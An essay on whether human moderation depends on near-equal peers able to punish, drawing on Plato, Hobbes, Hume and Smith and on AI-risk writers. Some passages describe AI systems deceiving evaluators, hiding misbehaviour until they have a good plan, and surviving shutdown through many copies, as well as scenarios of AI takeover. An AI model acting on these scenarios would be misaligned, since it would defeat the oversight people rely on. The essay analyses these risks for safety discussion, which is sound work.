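# Does human restraint depend on having equals, and would AI systems have any?

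## Why human moderation might depend on equals

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from people to machines, because people are the only highly capable, goal-seeking agents that anyone has long experience with. People want money, status, comfort or the victory of a cause, but they usually show restraint, doing far less than they could to get it. Whether this restraint gives any reason to expect the same from AI systems depends on its source. One possible source is that people live among others about as powerful as themselves, who can punish them for going too far.

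Children learn values imperfectly from examples, and as adults they disagree about justice, pleasure and loyalty, yet people rarely devote the whole world to one of those values. Developers also train AI systems imperfectly on examples. Grace (2022) draws a hopeful parallel in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. If the two processes are alike, the errors in a machine's values may be about as large as the ordinary differences between people, and more training data could shrink them. A future controlled by such systems might then be no worse than one controlled by other people. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, adds in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that current models learn first from a huge body of human writing and acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations from it. He thinks this makes single-minded devotion to one narrow goal less certain than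 older theory assumed.

The fear on the other side is extreme pursuit, which means pushing a goal as far as possible at the cost of everything else. Grace illustrates it with room temperature. A person who wants a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns a dial, perhaps replaces a draughty window, and goes back to reading. A system much closer to a pure maximiser of 68 degrees would go on to upgrade the house, buy research, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire. It would need neither malice nor an exotic goal to do this. Each step raises the chance of the right temperature slightly, say from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and if the system values nothing else, the smallest gain outweighs any cost to other people. Designers seldom specify everything they care about. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports computer scientists' warning that this problem will grow as agents work with less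 oversight and get better at achieving measurable but incomplete goals.

The person may go back to reading for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. Warmth is one want among many. People also care less about distant payoffs, and Grace observes that they have goals years in advance but rarely a hundred years in advance. And hardly anyone could build a mining empire if they tried. But a good deal of human moderation occurs where someone does want more and could take it. In those cases, people may be moderate because others make them so, which is an objection to the hopeful inference. Grace partly grants this. She writes that particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable because it is not in their interests, and she expects incentives to restrain a narrower range of values when the creature is more capable.

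Joshua Fox and his fellow editors raise the objection in *Benevolence*, a 2012 wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. They state that being good to humans serves an AI system's other goals only while humans have roughly equal power to it. The equals that matter here are near-equal peers, who have enough power, alone or in a coalition, to punish anyone who harms them. Coalitions make such peers common. A heavyweight boxer can beat almost anyone he meets, but he still has near-equal peers, because four neighbours and a police officer can hold him down. If such peers account for most human moderation, human conduct is weak evidence of how a system without them would behave.

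### The shopkeeper's change

A customer pays for a £12 item with a £20 note, and the shopkeeper hands back £8. She might want to keep £5 of it but refrain because the customer may count the money, complain and tell the whole street. This is external enforcement, in which restraint comes from what others will do in response. Another shopkeeper would give the full £8 even to a customer too drunk to count it, with nobody else around, because she would feel that she had wronged him otherwise. She has internalised restraint, which persists when nobody can respond, because she cares about the norm or the victim. In 1785 Immanuel Kant used a similar case, a merchant who charges a child the same price as everyone else, to argue that honest dealing does not prove an honest motive.

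Watching the till for a year would not show which of the two women was acting out of fear. They might behave differently with a tourist who cannot read the coins and flies home that night. Even then the evidence would be unclear, since the fearful shopkeeper may give the right change out of habit, or because she cannot quite rule out that the tourist has a cousin in town.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2026) examines his own honesty through a dialogue between an inner pessimist and an inner optimist. When he is tempted to say something false, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist concludes that he is honest only because there is a slim chance of exposure, and that nothing would hold back a far more capable system that could devise lies nobody could conceivably detect. The optimist notices that Byrnes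 worries about exposure even when the listener would not much mind the lie, and that he happily contradicts people in public when he knows they will think less of him for it. Someone concerned only with his standing would do neither. On this reading, Byrnes is protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct.

Byrnes tentatively thinks that some motives survive extreme imbalances of power, but only when a particular kind of setup produces them. His introspection is weak evidence about people in general, especially since he calls himself more neurotic than most. Still, his example suggests that not every fear of exposure is merely a calculation about other people.

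The distinction matters in practice because purely external restraint lasts only as long as its enforcement. Byrnes warns that a ruthless system that fears exposure would wait until it had a really good plan. Until then, its record could look as clean as that of a system with scruples.

### Four channels of enforcement

A sanction is any penalty that others impose on someone for breaking a norm. Sanctions reach an offender in four main ways, and the shopkeeper who keeps the £5 could face all four.

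| Channel | What the shopkeeper faces | What it relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | A court fines her | An authority stronger than she is |
| Shunning | Regular customers go elsewhere | Her need for their custom |
| Retaliation | The cheated customer cheats her back | The victim's own strength |
| Reputation | Strangers count their change or stay away | News that travels and attaches to the right person |

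The LessWrong entry lists similar reasons why people cooperate, and adds that people want to signal that they really are altruistic, to the extent that their true motives are visible. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports a shorter explanation from a talk by Fox, who attributed this self-interested benevolence to others' ability to "monitor, punish, and reward".

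These channels depend on three conditions. Somebody has to notice the act, the responder has to be able to make the offender worse off, and the offender has to need something from others later. The third condition matters most for shunning and reputation. A fine or a blow can hurt someone who wants nobody's goodwill, but only if that person has something others can take or harm, such as property, freedom or a body.

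A little arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Let *g* be the gain from the act, *p* the chance that someone notices and responds, and *c* the cost they can then impose. An agent that cares only about its own payoff holds back when *p* × *c* is greater than *g*. Suppose the shopkeeper stands to gain £5, runs a one-in-fifty risk of discovery, and would lose £400 in trade. Her expected loss is £8, so honesty pays. With the departing tourist, *c* might fall to £1, and then she profits from cheating even if discovery is certain. (Where the same parties meet again and again, *c* also includes the future dealings at stake, and the sum depends on how much the future counts.)

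An AI system that outclassed humans could lower *p*. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the pace, scale and opacity of modern systems already make them very hard to supervise. They add that AI agents lack the social norms and institutions that make it reasonably safe to delegate work to people. Using other AI systems as monitors helps only if they can keep up, and *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that more capable agents can learn to deceive both less capable models and human evaluators.

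Detection is also harder when many copies of the same trained model run at once, each with its own task and memory. Ten copies could each take a step that looks harmless on its own, and an observer who saw the resulting damage might not know which of them to hold responsible.

Others may also be less able to punish an AI system. Prison is no threat to software, and people who ordered a shutdown could do little to a system able to evade it. If an operator deleted one of ten thousand copies, the rest would keep running. A footnote in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) mentions the extreme case of many copies of one superintelligence, all with the same goal, where the goal makes no reference to the individual copy. Deleting one of these copies would take away nothing it valued for its own sake, and the copies would not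 be one another's peers, because they would have no separate interests to defend against each other.

Because copies of a model are alike, the penalty for misbehavior can also be more severe. A developer who catches one copy misbehaving has reason to distrust every other copy, and can retrain or withdraw the whole model. A human offender rarely exposes thousands of others to punishment. The threat deters misbehavior only if the developer keeps the power to carry it out and the model's goals give it some reason to avoid being retrained or withdrawn.

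The need for others may well outlast the other two conditions. Grace points out that people get most of their power from their society's stored knowledge, trade and means of coordination. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians. A system somewhat cleverer than any single person would therefore still depend on what people sell it, teach it and permit it to do. To stop needing them, it would have to replace much of what a society does. It might do this, for example, through large numbers of cooperating copies of itself.

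### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about whether restraint depends on having equals tend to mix up three questions: what first made people restrained, what keeps them restrained now, and whether either would apply to an AI system.

People may stay restrained after the enforcement that first restrained them is gone. A girl whose parents punished every lie may grow into a woman who tells the truth even when nobody could ever check. Something similar could be true of the species if groups that punished cheats favoured people who felt bad about cheating. So showing that peers created human restraint would not show that it disappears without them. But even a sincere conscience may need occasional support from peers, through real approval and real exposure. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue argues this on the ground that people's behaviour deteriorates both in isolation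 and when they have unchecked power over others.

Facts about people do not settle whether an AI system would have restraint. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might make a system kinder. It might see that kindness serves its interests, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare in itself. They judged these routes insufficient or unlikely in highly intelligent systems unless someone deliberately designed for them.

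The LessWrong entry gives a reason to doubt the last of these. A system with one goal has reason to avoid acquiring a different one, because it would then do less to achieve the first. This is a fair argument about changes a system chooses for itself, but it has less force against changes that developers make during training, which the system does not choose, just as children do not choose their moral education.

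Byrnes thinks the answer depends on how developers build the system. He attributes much of human norm-following to what he calls Approval Reward, an inborn signal that makes us feel good when others think well of us, or when we imagine they would. Large language models show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people, though researchers dispute whether it would last as the models grow more powerful. Agents that learn from a programmed reward would have no Approval Reward unless programmers added it, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how. Much of his gloom comes from his expectation that reward-based learning will produce the most powerful systems, whereas Amodei bases his hope on existing models. Today's leading models combine imitation with reward-based training, so neither case fits them exactly.

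The field is divided among three views. The first, which has forerunners in Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, is that people hold back because others can punish them, a reason that a system with no near-equal peers would lack. The second is that restraint becomes part of character as people come to care about norms and victims for their own sake, and that suitable training might bring an AI system to do the same. The third is that even a very capable AI system would answer to others, because it would face institutions, trading partners and rival systems able to penalize it. According to *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, the Foresight Institute hopes in its book *Gaming the Future* that a variety of AI systems could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the best-known pessimists about AI, denies that having many co-equal systems would be enough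 for humanity to survive.

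## The view that only equals impose restraint

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato's brother Glaucon argues that people behave well because others could punish them for behaving badly. He does not believe this, but he keeps hearing it from other people and has never heard a good answer, so he makes the best case he can to get one from Socrates.

Glaucon begins with the origin of justice. People would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, he says, and they most dread being wronged with no means of revenge. Hardly anyone is strong enough to be sure of doing wrong without also suffering it, so people agree on laws and call it just to obey them. In his view, someone who could do wrong safely would be mad to join the agreement.

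Glaucon then tells the story of a shepherd in Lydia who climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. The shepherd discovers that the ring makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon asks Socrates to imagine two such rings, one worn by a just man and one by an unjust man. He predicts that both men would soon steal from the market, walk into any house, and sleep with or kill whomever they liked. People would privately think a man a fool if he didn't use the ring, but they would praise him in public because they feared being wronged themselves.

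In the shopkeeper's sum, the ring reduces *p*, the chance that someone notices and responds, to zero, but it doesn't change *c*, the cost that others can impose. The shepherd is no stronger, and a guard who happened to grab his arm could still kill him. Glaucon's story is therefore about secrecy, and it only partly fits a system so powerful that it could act in full view. Glaucon is also predicting the result of an experiment that nobody can run. Socrates spends most of the *Republic* replying that injustice damages the wrongdoer's own soul, which is a claim about character.

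### Hobbes on the weakest and the strongest

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes claims that people are naturally equal in that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. People can differ greatly in talent and strength and still meet this low standard, because even the strongest are vulnerable while asleep. Hobbes thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, and half-jokingly cites as evidence that everyone is content with his own share of wit.

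In Hobbes's account, equality leads to war when there is no common power to enforce peace. Two people who want the same thing each have a fair hope of winning it and know that the other does too, so fear gives both a reason to strike first. But since nobody can expect to win such a war for good, everybody has a reason to accept a sovereign who will punish whoever breaks the peace. Near equality explains why people would agree to this arrangement, but the sovereign does the enforcing. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, borrows the idea in discussing an "AI Leviathan" that could enforce rules on malicious or power-seeking AI systems, and it warns that humans might lose control of the enforcer.

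Hobbes also considered what would follow if someone had no equals. In chapter 31 he derives God's right to rule from irresistible power rather than from God's having created people. He adds that if any man had possessed such power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. Hobbes could treat this as a remark about theology because every human ruler grows old and depends on guards. If an AI system ever had irresistible power, his argument for peace on equal terms would give it no reason to accept those terms.

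### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume described the same situation from the side of the strong in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines a species of rational creatures living among people, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. They could own no property and would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Only our compassion and kindness would restrain us. Hume would not call this a society, because he thinks a society requires some degree of equality.

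Hume's reason is that rules of justice exist because they are useful. Two farmers who could each raid the other's barn both gain from a rule against raiding. If one could always raid without any harm to himself, he would gain nothing from the rule, and Hume concludes that it would never arise.

Hume then gives three real cases. Animals, he says, are plainly in this position. Europeans were so much more powerful than the native peoples of America that they were tempted to imagine they stood in the same relation to them as to animals, and they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Men acting together have the physical strength to keep women in something like slavery, but Hume says that women commonly break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion, and come to share in the rights of society.

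Hume's readers disagree about which condition he had in mind. On the common reading, justice requires rough equality of power. Zagorac (2015) adopts this reading in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, listing rough equality alongside Hume's two better-known conditions, moderate scarcity of goods and moderate selfishness. On her account, justice holds among those who can hurt one another, and humanity governs how we treat those who cannot hurt us.

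The rival reading makes interdependence the condition: the strong must have to deal with the weak on terms that the weak can affect, whether by winning a fight or by other means. Hume's remark about women supports this reading, since the women in his example gain their rights without becoming stronger. In *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, Cruise (2020) weighs physical power against interdependence and rejects what he calls the Standard Account of Hume's conditions. He also denies that Hume valued justice for serving self-interest. He interprets Hume as saying that justice comes from conventions that solve important shared problems in a way that people would approve from the "General Point of View", Hume's name for a standpoint that corrects for the judge's own position.

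Hume's passage about the creatures cannot settle the matter, because they lack both kinds of leverage. They cannot fight, and they cannot withhold anything, since they must hand over whatever we want as soon as we want it. A species that was physically helpless but grew all our food would be a better test, but Hume does not discuss one.

The two readings differ on when humans would lose the protection of justice in their dealings with an AI system. If justice needs rough equality of power, they would lose it as soon as the system could defeat them. If justice needs interdependence, they would keep it, possibly for years longer, while the system still relied on them to run power stations, make chips and sign contracts. On both readings, the protection would end once the system could do without people.

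### How much the laws of humanity protect

Unlike Glaucon, Hume thought that the strong would have a motive to be gentle even if they had nobody to fear. On Zagorac's account, Hume's "humanity" is a disinterested preference for the well-being of others. It arises from sympathy, the capacity to catch other people's feelings, which Hume thought almost everyone has. We can feel humanity towards people who cannot return the favour or do not even know that we exist, and towards a character in a play. This is internalised restraint, which makes it hard to claim Hume as a straightforward supporter of the view that only equals impose restraint.

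Zagorac thinks the feeling of humanity that Hume relies on protects the vulnerable too little. People can feel it toward anyone, but they mostly act on it for those near them. A person who sees distant suffering can always suppose that somebody closer will help. Being near others does not guarantee protection either, because the greatest threats to vulnerable people often come from their own circle, and because kindness is a tendency that may not lead to action. Hume treats some kindness as a duty, such as a father's care for his children or the help the rich owe the needy. But he does not require people to be kind to everyone who needs it, and he admires people who do so for going beyond what is ordinary.

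Hume himself provided some of the best evidence against relying on humanity. In a 1752 essay, which class notes from Pomona College present alongside the passage on the creatures, he wrote that people who have held great authority over others since infancy commonly show little humanity. He said domestic slavery had turned every man of rank in the ancient world into a "petty tyrant". So humanity, which is supposed to replace justice among unequals, may wear away in people who grow up without equals. The notes also correct a claim in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that someone who deprives us of our bodily advantages gains nothing by it. Slaveholders gained a good deal by it, and Hume knew that slavery existed.

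### The objection that this abandons the weak

Many philosophers have thought that something must be wrong with a theory that gives the weakest no claim to justice. Brian Barry made this objection in *Theories of Justice* (1989) to theories of "mutual advantage", which treat justice as terms that self-interested parties would each gain by accepting. The others would gain nothing by agreeing to terms with someone who can neither help nor harm them. Yet most people think justice matters most when power is extremely unequal. Cruise notes that Barry and Martha Nussbaum both worry that Hume's theory cannot explain what is wrong with oppression, but he thinks they underestimate what a follower of Hume could say about it.

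Allen Buchanan, writing in 1990, objected to making anyone's rights depend on an ability to contribute. He pointed out that this ability depends partly on the kind of cooperation a society has chosen. A man who cannot read may be a valuable farmhand but have nothing to contribute once all the work moves into offices. If the powerful choose the scheme, they also choose who counts as a contributor, and a theory that starts from the contributors gives no way to judge whether they chose fairly. Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) extended the objection to people with serious disabilities, citizens of poor countries and animals. She also observed that everyone is helpless in infancy, and many people are again in illness or old age, so a bargain between independent adults leaves out a large part of every life.

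In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive moral constraints solely from the rational pursuit of one's own interests. He accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities therefore "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Able people may still care for them out of affection, but if that affection were missing, Gauthier's theory would provide no other reason to do so.

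This debate is about what the strong owe to the weak, whereas the debate about AI is largely about what the strong will do. Even if Barry and Nussbaum are right that a morality of mutual advantage is a bad morality, powerful agents might follow it. Their objection does bear on what developers should aim for. An AI system that sincerely accepted Gauthier's morality would keep every bargain it made with humans while they had something to offer, and would believe it owed them nothing afterwards. A developer who watched it while humans still had something to offer might well conclude that it was good.

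### The argument applied to AI

Writers on AI took up the argument to answer a hopeful extrapolation. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), scholars had observed that people became nicer, less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually, and some inferred that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would be benevolent too. Fox and Shulman replied in 2010 that the trend gives no such assurance.

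They start by agreeing with the optimists that cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that cares nothing for others will often treat them well. Fox called this instrumental benevolence. It lasts only while others can monitor, reward and punish the agent, and humans may be unable to do that with a superintelligence. According to Cannon, who heard Fox's presentation, Fox illustrated its limits with the way people treat animals, particularly horses.

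Cannon was unconvinced, and pointed to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. He is right that people now protect animals that cannot force them to. But some people care about horses, and they persuade, shame or prosecute others who do not. This supports the idea that people can care about the powerless without fearing them, but it also shows that their concern gets much of its effect from sanctions among near equals. A single agent more powerful than all others would have no peers to sanction it, so its restraint would depend on its own concern.

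A disposition to be kind might also outlast the circumstances that made it advantageous. In a version of this idea, Gauthier argued that someone whose character others can partly read does better to become a person who really keeps agreements than one who breaks them whenever that is to their advantage. In a simplified form of his argument, an agreement is worth £10 to someone who keeps it and £20 to someone who cheats. Every possible partner is honest, deals only with people who seem honest, and judges character correctly with probability *r*. An honest agent then earns 10*r* pounds on average. A cheat gets a deal only when the partner misjudges him, so he earns 20(1 − *r*) pounds on average. The honest agent earns more when *r* is greater than two-thirds.

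Now suppose the agent can take £10 by force from anyone who refuses to deal. The honest agent gets £10 with or without an agreement. The cheat gets £10 from partners who see through him and £20 from those who do not, so he never does worse than the honest agent, however good people are at judging character. The agent therefore has an incentive to acquire an honest disposition only while he needs other people's consent.

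A disposition acquired while the agent was still weak might survive after it becomes powerful, though Fox and Shulman thought this unlikely without deliberate design. The LessWrong entry mentions a moral shift that Kant described, in which someone who was kind for a reward comes to value kindness in itself. The entry also argues that a system has reason to keep its existing goal, which counts against such a shift. By the same argument, though the entry doesn't mention it, a system that already valued human welfare for its own sake when it became powerful would have reason to keep valuing it. The danger is a system that valued kindness only as a means to something else.

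Fox and Shulman also considered whether a superintelligence might happen to have goals that are good for people. Fox thought that neither simple nor complex goals made this likely. A system pursuing a simple goal could use up things that humans value. Complex goals are no safer, because humans could survive in only a narrow range of the vast number of ways to arrange the universe's atoms. Cannon answered that a system that destroyed the setting in which its goal made sense would defeat itself, and he doubted that it would deserve to be called superintelligent. His answer works for some goals, such as making money, which needs an economy, but not for any goal that a system could pursue in an empty world. His better objection is that natural minds, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals that adjust their behaviour to the context, so it may be wrong to assume one fixed goal.

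In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a further reason not to assume that a machine would share even the motives behind human restraint. An evolved social species might be expected to resent free-riders and worry about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about either for its own sake. Bostrom was describing what is possible, and his point is weaker for systems that learn from human writing.

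Fox concluded that nobody should count on a superintelligence becoming benevolent by itself and that people should work carefully to build benevolence in, and Cannon agreed completely. Fox did not conclude that a superintelligence would be hostile. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is blunter. It advises against making deals with AI systems at all, because they probably won't value promise-keeping in itself and because nobody will be able to punish them for breaking their word once they are superintelligent. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents the fear that such a system would prey on humans as conventional wisdom and traces it to Montesquieu's remark that "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it", though in its own model the system cooperates when humans can credibly threaten sanctions.

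Contributors to online forums about AI risk have since used the argument against the hope that AI systems will resemble people. Fox and Shulman worried about minds with alien goals, whereas these writers worry about minds with ordinary ones. They say that most people behave much worse when nobody can punish them, and that powerful groups have usually treated powerless ones badly, as the histories of enclosure and colonial rule suggest. So if developers made AI systems as decent as the average person, and the systems then grew too strong to punish, humans could expect similar treatment. Other contributors reply that rulers with similar power have differed greatly in cruelty, so individual character must make some difference. The pessimists answer that when plunder offers large gains, the pressure towards it outlasts the decent individuals, and would also influence which AI systems get built.

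These are opinions from comment threads, and a few historical examples do not show how the average person would behave. But they expose a gap in the hopeful argument Grace described, that imperfect training leaves an AI system with values about as far from ours as one person's are from another's. A difference of that size is tolerable between neighbours, who can stop each other, but might be disastrous in an agent that nobody can stop.

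### What the view has to show

Using this argument against optimism about AI requires establishing two claims. The first is that external enforcement is the main restraint on people now, whatever part it played in their upbringing or evolution. Glaucon's claim that nobody would resist the ring is much stronger than the argument needs. It would be enough if people who wanted more, and could safely take it from someone unable to respond, usually did. Even a smaller proportion would be worrying at high stakes. In a town of equals, a conscience that fails one time in twenty leads to some thefts and some arrests, but a single failure by an agent with no equals might put it beyond correction.

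Second, the pessimists must show that nothing else would restrain an AI system in place of equals. Training might give it something like Hume's humanity, or it might go on needing people for longer than the pessimists expect. Institutions and rival systems might also make restraint advantageous to it. Showing that all of these would fail is hard, since it means proving a negative about systems that nobody has built yet. Fox's conclusion that nobody should rely on benevolence arising by itself is much easier to defend. It is enough to defeat the inference from human moderation to safe AI, but it does not show that a powerful AI system would lack restraint.

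## The view that restraint becomes part of character

People who think restraint becomes part of character can accept that punishment first taught humans to hold back. They claim that most people now hold back because they care about the norm or the victim. If so, losing their equals would change people's behaviour much less than Glaucon predicted.

Adam Smith gave the classic account in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how it would look to an impartial spectator, a well-informed onlooker with no stake in the matter. They learn this from real onlookers. A man who grew up entirely alone, Smith says, could no more judge his own feelings than the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror. But once people have learned to see themselves from outside, their imagined spectator can disagree with the real ones. Praise for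 something they never did gives them little satisfaction, because they want to deserve approval as well as receive it.

Smith tests the idea by imagining a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man says some sad things, goes back to business and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were to lose his little finger the next day. But he would be horrified at the thought of saving the finger by sacrificing a hundred million strangers, none of whom could harm him. Smith thinks benevolence is far too feeble to explain this, and credits conscience instead. If he is right, people will refuse to harm distant strangers even if Hume's "humanity" towards them is as weak as its critics say.

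This is only Smith's confident guess about what people would do. He also admitted that the spectator in the mind often needs a real spectator to rouse it, and that conscience fails most in wars and factional quarrels, when everyone nearby has the same bias. So Smith still thinks peers help keep a conscience working.

Social scientists use the term "norm internalisation" for the process by which following a norm becomes an end in itself. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) simulated how this might evolve. Their agents could contribute to group efforts and punish free-riders, and at first they placed no value on following norms for their own sake. A tendency to value them evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups encouraged members to punish free-riders. Most agents came to value norms only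 moderately, so their behaviour still depended partly on what they stood to lose. A simulation cannot establish what happened to our ancestors, but this one supports the idea that a history of punishment can produce agents who no longer act only from fear of it.

### Why caring can be cheaper than calculating

Conscience adds another term, *n*, to the shopkeeper's sum. This is the amount of money that would just make up for how bad she would feel about cheating. She then holds back when *p* × *c* + *n* is greater than *g*. With the departing tourist, *p* × *c* is at most £1 and *g* is £5. If cheating would bother her as much as losing £20, she still hands over the full change.

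The shopkeeper might not be richer without the £20 conscience. Suppose she could cheat one customer in fifty in perfect safety. Out of 4,000 customers that makes 80, worth £400 to her at £5 each. A single mistake about one of the other 3,920 could cost her £400 in lost trade and wipe out the gain. She would also have to size up every customer and remember whom she had cheated. A shopkeeper who would be ashamed to cheat saves herself this trouble. If she adopted honesty only as a policy, she would be tempted to make an exception whenever a case looked safe, and she would be back to judging cases.

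The philosopher Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, notes that people who judge actions by their results often defend rules and virtues on the grounds that a limited mind may do better by following them than by working out each case, even when breaking a rule looks beneficial. He adds that those who can be trusted not to grab power often benefit from that trust.

Both advantages shrink as an agent becomes more capable. A system that could judge the risk of detection quickly and almost always accurately would save little by having a conscience. If it could take what it wanted by force, it would not need people's trust either. High stakes are also a problem, because a conscience that outweighs only a £20 gain will not prevent a £20,000 theft. Some people, though, would not betray a friend for any sum, and for them *n* has no limit. So these advantages help explain why people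 have consciences, but they give a far more capable system little reason to acquire one.

### The slow aliens

Carlsmith discusses a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman in an interview. Yudkowsky asks Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by aliens who move extremely slowly compared with him. They want a very different society from the one he would like, and they practise something like factory farming. Fridman is strong enough to kill them all and get away with it. Yudkowsky grants that Fridman is presumably nice and would not slaughter the aliens while escaping, and Fridman eventually agrees.

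The aliens are in much the same position as Hume's powerless creatures, so fear cannot be what protects them. Carlsmith argues that a nice person gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. The aliens' desire not to die is therefore a reason not to kill them, although other reasons might outweigh it. Yudkowsky replies that this sort of niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AI systems will not have it by default in a form we would like.

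Fridman's answer is weak evidence about what he would do. He was predicting his own behaviour in front of a large audience, which would have thought less of him if he had said he would kill everyone. Refusing to kill everyone also shows little restraint, since a man might spare the aliens' lives and still take over their government. Yudkowsky encourages Fridman to consider doing that, and appeals to the suffering he could end.

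Carlsmith therefore changes the example so that the aliens are peaceful, cause no suffering, and spend all their resources on making paperclips. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, even though he would much rather see the resources go to something more enjoyable. Kindness and restraint can lead to different choices. A very kind agent might overthrow the farming aliens for the sake of their animals, whereas a restrained one would need a strong reason to interfere with anyone.

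In another of Carlsmith's examples, a group of people who love paperclips obey every law, trade fairly and gradually become more powerful than everyone else combined. He asks the reader to suppose that they will still respect other people's rights once nobody can force them to. This lets him consider whether their dominance would be bad in itself, and he thinks turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But proponents of the argument from equals dispute the assumption that the group's restraint would last. Carlsmith also observes that present-day societies back their boundaries with hard power as well as ethics, and he wants them to keep doing so.

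Still, many people would find the slaughter horrible rather than merely risky, and anyone who thinks only equals restrain us has to explain that reaction. It is less clear how much the reaction should raise our hopes for AI. One participant in an exchange in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* puts rough numbers on an opponent's argument to check that he has understood it. The argument is that humans, the only minds we have seen so far, came to care at least a little about what other creatures want, so perhaps we should start with a 50 per cent chance that this will happen again. Peculiarities of human history might lower the figure to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent. The participant suspects that much of the disagreement is about what "caring" in a reasonable way involves. The starting figure is also shaky because all humans share one evolutionary history, which makes eight billion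 kind people weaker evidence than they would be if each had evolved separately.

### Davidson's comparison with a random human

The human example may even set too low a standard. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human. He presents this as a rough note and is not very confident in it.

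Davidson's main reason is the difference in training. Natural selection favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness because nobody can read other people's thoughts or watch them all day. Developers can monitor a model constantly during training, and much of that training rewards it for being honest, open-minded and kind. He thought the models of early 2025 were already much nicer, more patient and more selfless than people. On this argument, near-equals teach morality rather poorly because they miss so much of what a person thinks and does.

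But training of this kind rewards a model for *appearing* nice, as Davidson acknowledges, and developers may increasingly reward very capable systems for tricking them. He also expects a smaller share of future training to focus on kindness. Much of the rest would be software and research tasks scored by a program, which could teach a model to finish on time and do only what the task requires. Davidson suggests instead putting a model training as a software engineer in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grading how it treats them.

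A more basic difficulty is that the AI system that seizes power will not be an average one. Davidson is much less certain about the values of AI systems than about those of humans, and this can reverse the comparison. Suppose human decency scores are equally likely to be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, while AI scores are equally likely to be 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12. AI systems then average 6 and humans average 5. But if those who seize power are the ones who score below 4, the humans among them score 3 and the AI systems average 1.5.

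Davidson doubts that the selection works quite like this. He argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its respect for law, property and freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. An AI takeover would mean that training had failed to instil cooperation, but it might still have instilled decent goals. A human who took over would likely be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative, and humans are capable of sadism and revenge. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

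Even if Davidson is right, his argument is mainly about what an agent would do with power after overcoming every restraint on taking it. He says that nice AI systems may still seek power, as humans do. His comparison therefore gives more reason to hope that AI systems will have good values than that they will refrain from imposing them.

### Whether secure power brings out better conduct

Davidson also suggests that a human ruler might behave more morally after securing his power, since people often do bad things as a means to an end, and a ruler with enormous wealth and no rivals would have less need to. Some participants in online debates about AI in 2026 went much further, arguing that having no equals could make a person better because equals are also rivals.

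The argument has four premises. Most people wish others more good than harm. Their conduct, and in time their character, depends heavily on how safe they feel. Past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed, competition or ignorance, since even the most powerful could lose everything in a coup and few heard honest advice. Finally, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, more wealth than he could use, and the truth whenever he asked for it. He could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and over decades or centuries he could reconsider his early mistakes. Supporters accept that a sadistic ruler would be a catastrophe, and they have put the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent.

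Critics answer that no amount of security removes the wish for admiration. Many people who are physically safe and well off still worry constantly about what others think, and an anxious ruler could reshape a whole culture to flatter himself. He might not want honest advice, and could order his AI system to agree with him. Comfort might leave him idle instead of wise. One critic imagined a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and faces only the difficulties he requests, and saw no reason to expect him to become a good adult. Critics also point out that King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly, which suggests that the gap in power mattered more than his character. Supporters reply that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with unlimited wealth would have no such motive. The competition to become that ruler might still favour ruthless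 people.

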